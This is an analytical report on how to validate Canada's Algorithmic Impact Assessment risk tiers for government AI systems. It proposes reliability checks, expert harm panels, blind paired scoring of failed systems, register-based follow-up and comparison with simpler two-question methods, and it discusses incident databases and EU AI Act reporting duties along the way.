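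Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, used a language model to write 339 short scenarios, each meant to fit one of four EU risk levels. They then tested a system that looks up passages of the Act before classifying a scenario. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for prohibited uses and 0.85 for high-risk ones. This is a good result for an automated system, but the language model was given a level to aim for when it wrote each scenario. Real project descriptions are messier, and the people who write them may prefer a lower level.

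A language model could still help with validation by scoring hundreds of systems for little money, provided it first matched the three human teams on the 40 systems without being tuned on them. Running the same model three times wouldn't replace the three teams, because a consistent model will also repeat its mistakes. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 repeated its own rating 94% of the time on average.

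### Ask people who know the harms

The second study tests the form's content. For each kind of decision, such as benefits or immigration, researchers recruit about 20 people, including former applicants, caseworkers, appeal lawyers and technical specialists. Before seeing the form, each person lists the ways an AI system used for that decision could hurt someone. The researchers then check whether the form has a scored question for each harm the panel considers serious. Text boxes don't count because they earn no points.

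The panel has to be fairly large to catch the less obvious harms. If a share *p* of people would think of a particular harm, the chance that all *n* members of a panel miss it is

(1 − p)^n

For a harm that one person in five would mention, that is 11% with ten people and 1% with 20.

The panel also judges the questions already on the form. Charles Lawshe, an American psychologist, proposed a simple measure for this in 1975. Each panellist says whether a question is essential, and

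content validity ratio = (number who say "essential" − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the size of the panel. The ratio is 1 if everyone says "essential" and 0 if half of them do. A sensible minimum for keeping a question is 16 votes out of 20, a ratio of 0.6. If the panellists were tossing coins, fewer than one of the AIA's 65 risk questions would be likely to get that many votes.

A checklist should have a scored question for every serious harm, because a system can't get points for a harm the checklist leaves out. The AIA would probably fail this test now, since it has no question about how many people a system affects.

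Researchers can test a checklist against documented failures by finding the feature that caused each harm and looking for a scored question about it. For example, ArriveCAN could order people into quarantine without any recorded action by an officer, and the form had no question about that. Researchers don't need to know how common the failures are to do this check.

The Government of Canada already recommends consulting people from affected groups during peer review at Levels II to IV, where possible, so departments could collect some of these lists as part of their normal work. Level I systems get no peer review, so their clients would need separate panels. Panellists also can't name a harm that nobody has noticed, such as a benefit payment that was too low.

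### Score past failures blind

The third study is the first to compare scores with outcomes. Researchers collect 50 government AI systems with documented failures and pair each with a system that does the same job and has no known failure. Assessors score all 100 from documents written before launch, without knowing which ones failed. If the form works, the failed system should usually score higher than its partner.

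Requiring the failed system to score higher in 70% of pairs would put the AIA roughly level with the instruments that courts and hospitals use to predict violence, which may be good enough for a form that only has to justify a review. If the failed system scored higher in 35 of 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 83%, clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. If the true figure is 70%, researchers need about 47 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the form beats guessing.

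Finding 50 failures will be hard. The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, but most entries have nothing to do with government software. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme, and eight fall under public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions. One of those eight concerns a private company, the chat service Discord, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. At that rate the whole database would contain roughly 100 such cases, many of them without pre-launch documents. Researchers would have to pool cases from several countries and also search court judgments and ombudsman reports.

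Pairing incidents with use cases has become easier. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method from Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software. A language model reads an incident report and writes the statement of purpose that the system's owners might have written before launch. Software then compares this statement with similar summaries of other organisations' systems. Matching by a system's purpose works better than matching by the vendor's name, because one popular model can have hundreds of unrelated uses.

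A statement of purpose written this way also hides the outcome from the assessors. However, the language model has information about the failure when it writes the statement, and may include hints of it. Some systems are also too famous to disguise. The researchers should ask assessors to guess which system in each pair failed. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding hasn't worked.

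In the versions of the AIA that Canada used for its Employment Insurance model, intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation added 3 points. Journalists look harder at systems already under scrutiny, so those systems' failures are more likely to be documented. The form could then seem to predict failure when it was partly predicting press coverage. The researchers should calculate every result with and without the question about scrutiny and litigation.

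Pairing also limits what the study can measure. If both systems in a pair decide on benefits, they get the same points for working in a sensitive area, so the pair can't show whether those points help predict failure. And because the researchers choose how many failures to include, the study can't estimate how often systems fail in practice. Suppose 70% of the failed systems and 40% of the others score at Level II or above. Within the study, 64% of the systems at those levels would be failures. If only 2% of all government systems fail, the figure in practice would be 3.4%.

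### Follow a register and count the harms

Only the fourth study can show whether higher tiers are associated with more harm in ordinary use. A government freezes each system's score on the day it goes live, then counts serious harms over the following years. Reviewers who don't know a system's tier decide which events qualify.

The harm rate at Level II should be at least double the rate at Level I. If systems were split evenly between the two levels, reviewing all the Level II systems would then cover two-thirds of the harm, compared with half for a random sample of the same size. A much smaller gain would hardly justify a form with 106 questions.

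The medical guideline of at least 100 events also makes sense for AI risk tiers. Suppose a study found 14 harms at Level II and seven at Level I, with equal numbers of systems. The harm rate is twice as high at Level II, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 5.0, so the levels might not differ. With 66 and 33 harms, the interval would be 1.3 to 3.0.

The number of system-years (one system followed for one year) that a study needs is

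system-years = 100 / yearly rate of harm

The next table compares this with two public registers and the published AIAs. The 2024 US federal inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, and Canada's register lists 409 systems.

| Systems with a serious harm each year | System-years needed | Years with the US inventory | Years with Canada's register | Years with 26 published AIAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
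| 10% | 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 38 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 2.9 | 12 | 192 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 12 | 49 | 769 |

The 2% rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the real rate. The registers are also less useful than their size suggests. Most systems on Canada's register are internal tools, and the US government doesn't score its systems with the AIA, so someone would have to score them first.

Systems also change while researchers follow them. ArriveCAN had a new release roughly every five days, so a score from 2021 soon described an outdated version. Researchers could use the EU AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. After such a change, they would stop following the old version and start following the new one with a new score.

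Auditing ordinary decisions would give an answer much sooner than waiting for serious harms. Inspectors would recheck a random sample of, say, 200 decisions from each system and record the share that were wrong. Every system then contributes a number, including those that never cause a scandal. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of *r* between score and error rate, researchers need about

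n = (2.8 / arctanh r)² + 3

systems. For a correlation of 0.4, about what a good admissions formula achieves, that is 47. The audit would cover 9,400 decisions, and at 20 minutes each the rechecking would take about two person-years. It would miss privacy breaches and rare disasters, but it is the only design for linking scores to outcomes that Canada could complete within a few years.

### Could incident reports supply the outcomes?

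Audits are expensive, and three sources of incident reports already exist or are on the way.

| Source | What it counts | Where reports come from | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms from AI in use | Submissions, mostly of media reports, which editors process | Numbering at 1828 in mid-November |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, plus hazards that could plausibly lead to harm | Software that reads the news | About 19,565 entries in early December |
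| EU serious-incident reports | Four kinds of serious harm | Companies and public bodies that supply high-risk systems | Rules for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027 |

The same event can count in one source and not in another. OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*, counts Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a Greek prime minister's talk to students about fake videos as hazards. It also lists a breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations. The attackers were the ones using AI in that case, so the breach is not evidence of whether any department scored its own system correctly.

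All three also lack a denominator, meaning a count of comparable systems that caused no harm. If a database held 30 incidents from benefit systems and 10 from licensing systems, benefit systems would look more dangerous. But if there were 3,000 benefit systems and 200 licensing systems, the incident rates would be 1% and 5%, and licensing systems would be the bigger worry.

According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database was partly inspired by the programme that gives each known software flaw a public identifier. Kornilova and colleagues explain that the comparison fails because a flaw exists in the code whether or not anybody attacks it, while a hiring model harms people only when somebody uses it for an unsuitable purpose. Researchers could therefore test CVSS scores on a list that included the flaws nobody attacked, but there is no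 similar list of harmless AI uses.

Reporting is uneven too. At least 15 of the 148 incidents from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, the lead editor, had noticed fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, which a study with a two-year follow-up would have missed.

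The database added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 in the three months to July 2026. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, noted that there were more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The rise could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that editors and journalists are looking harder for incidents.

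Reviewers must also agree on how bad each incident was. The MIT pilot's kappa of 0.31 for severity suggests that one reviewer's rating is a poor criterion. Weighted kappa behaves much like reliability, and averaging the ratings of *k* reviewers raises reliability from *r* to

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging two reviewers' severity ratings raises reliability from 0.31 to 0.47, and averaging nine raises it to 0.80. Even a perfect checklist could correlate with a single reviewer's ratings at no more than √0.31, or 0.56. With the average of nine reviewers' ratings, the limit rises to about 0.9.

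### What Europe will collect

The EU's system will be stricter because reporting serious incidents is a legal duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

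Providers, the organisations that supply high-risk systems, must report an incident within 15 days of when they or the user become aware of it, or within ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Before they tell the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This would help researchers, who need to know which version failed.

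The amendments don't list the reporting duty among the parts of the Act that they postpone. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before the rules for listed uses start. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out that September and describes the duty as an early warning system. The Commission took comments until 7 November, and no final version seems to have followed.

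Some incidents may also fall outside the rules. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future ones.

The biggest gap for validation is that only providers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents. Providers who exempt a listed system from the high-risk class must still register it in a public EU database. Researchers will therefore know the names of exempted systems but not how often they cause harm, so they can't check whether the exemptions were right. Requiring the same reports for exempted systems would fix this and add little work, since those systems are supposed to cause few incidents.

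Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor each system's performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring records could be more useful than incident reports because they will cover systems that never fail badly. Researchers could compare error rates among the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, if regulators gave them access to the records. The Act requires the EU's AI Office to develop an "objective and participative" method for evaluating risk levels, and the Office could include such comparisons in it.

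### Safeguards can hide a score that works

The safeguards at higher levels could distort a test of the AIA, just as police protection may have distorted the test of DASH. Imagine 500 systems at Level I and 500 at Level II. Without safeguards, ten systems at Level I and 20 at Level II would cause a serious harm in a year. If peer review and the other Level II duties prevent half of the Level II harms, researchers will count ten at each level. They would conclude that the levels don't reflect risk, even though the form had sorted the systems well and the safeguards had worked.

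If *e* is the share of harm that the safeguards prevent, then

observed ratio = true ratio × (1 − e)

An observed ratio of 1 could mean that the form and the reviews are both useless, or that both work. The register study's pass mark therefore can't be applied fairly until someone has estimated *e*.

The Treasury Board could estimate the effect of peer review by giving it to a random half of Level I systems and comparing them with the rest. No client would lose any protection, because Level I systems currently get no review. Detecting a fall in serious harms from 2% to 1% of systems would take about 2,300 systems in each group, which is too many. Comparing error rates from audits would take only about 63 in each group, if error rates typically vary by 4 percentage points between systems and review lowers them by 2.

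Every new version of the form also creates a small natural experiment, because some unchanged systems may drop from Level II to Level I and lose their reviews. If their error rates then rise compared with those of systems that stayed at Level II, the reviews were probably doing some good. Canada has too few assessments to learn much from this comparison alone, but recording the data would take little effort.

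Reviewers could also record every defect they find before launch and whether it would have hurt clients. Counting those near misses as harms would credit the form for flagging dangers that the review then removed. Reviewers would have to examine a sample of Level I systems in the same way, or defects there would go undetected.

### Two plain questions as a rival

A form with 106 questions should classify risk better than methods that take much less work, not just better than chance. The obvious comparison is with two questions, such as whether a wrong decision could cause somebody to lose money, liberty or legal status, and how many people the system affects each year. Another is with an experienced official who reads a one-page description and picks a level.

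These comparisons add almost no work. In each study, the teams answer the two questions and choose a level by judgment before they open the form, so that they don't know its result when they make the other two ratings. Researchers then analyse all three ratings in the same way.

The alternative methods won't always give the same result as the form. The two questions would probably flag the Employment Insurance model for review, but the AIA rated it Level I in 2024. Without data on outcomes, nobody can tell which result was better.

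Research on predictions about people suggests that the form will probably beat the official's unaided judgment. Beating the two questions may be harder, since COMPAS did little better than a formula with two features. To justify its length, the form should beat the two questions by at least 10 percentage points in the share of pairs where the failed system is ranked higher.

Showing that the form is more accurate than the two questions takes a bigger study. Suppose the form is right in 70% of pairs, the two questions are right in 60%, and the form and the questions disagree on 30%. Researchers would need about 233 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, five times as many as they need to show that the form beats guessing. No country has that many documented failures of government AI. For some years, a government could therefore learn that its form beats guessing without learning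 whether the two questions would do as well.
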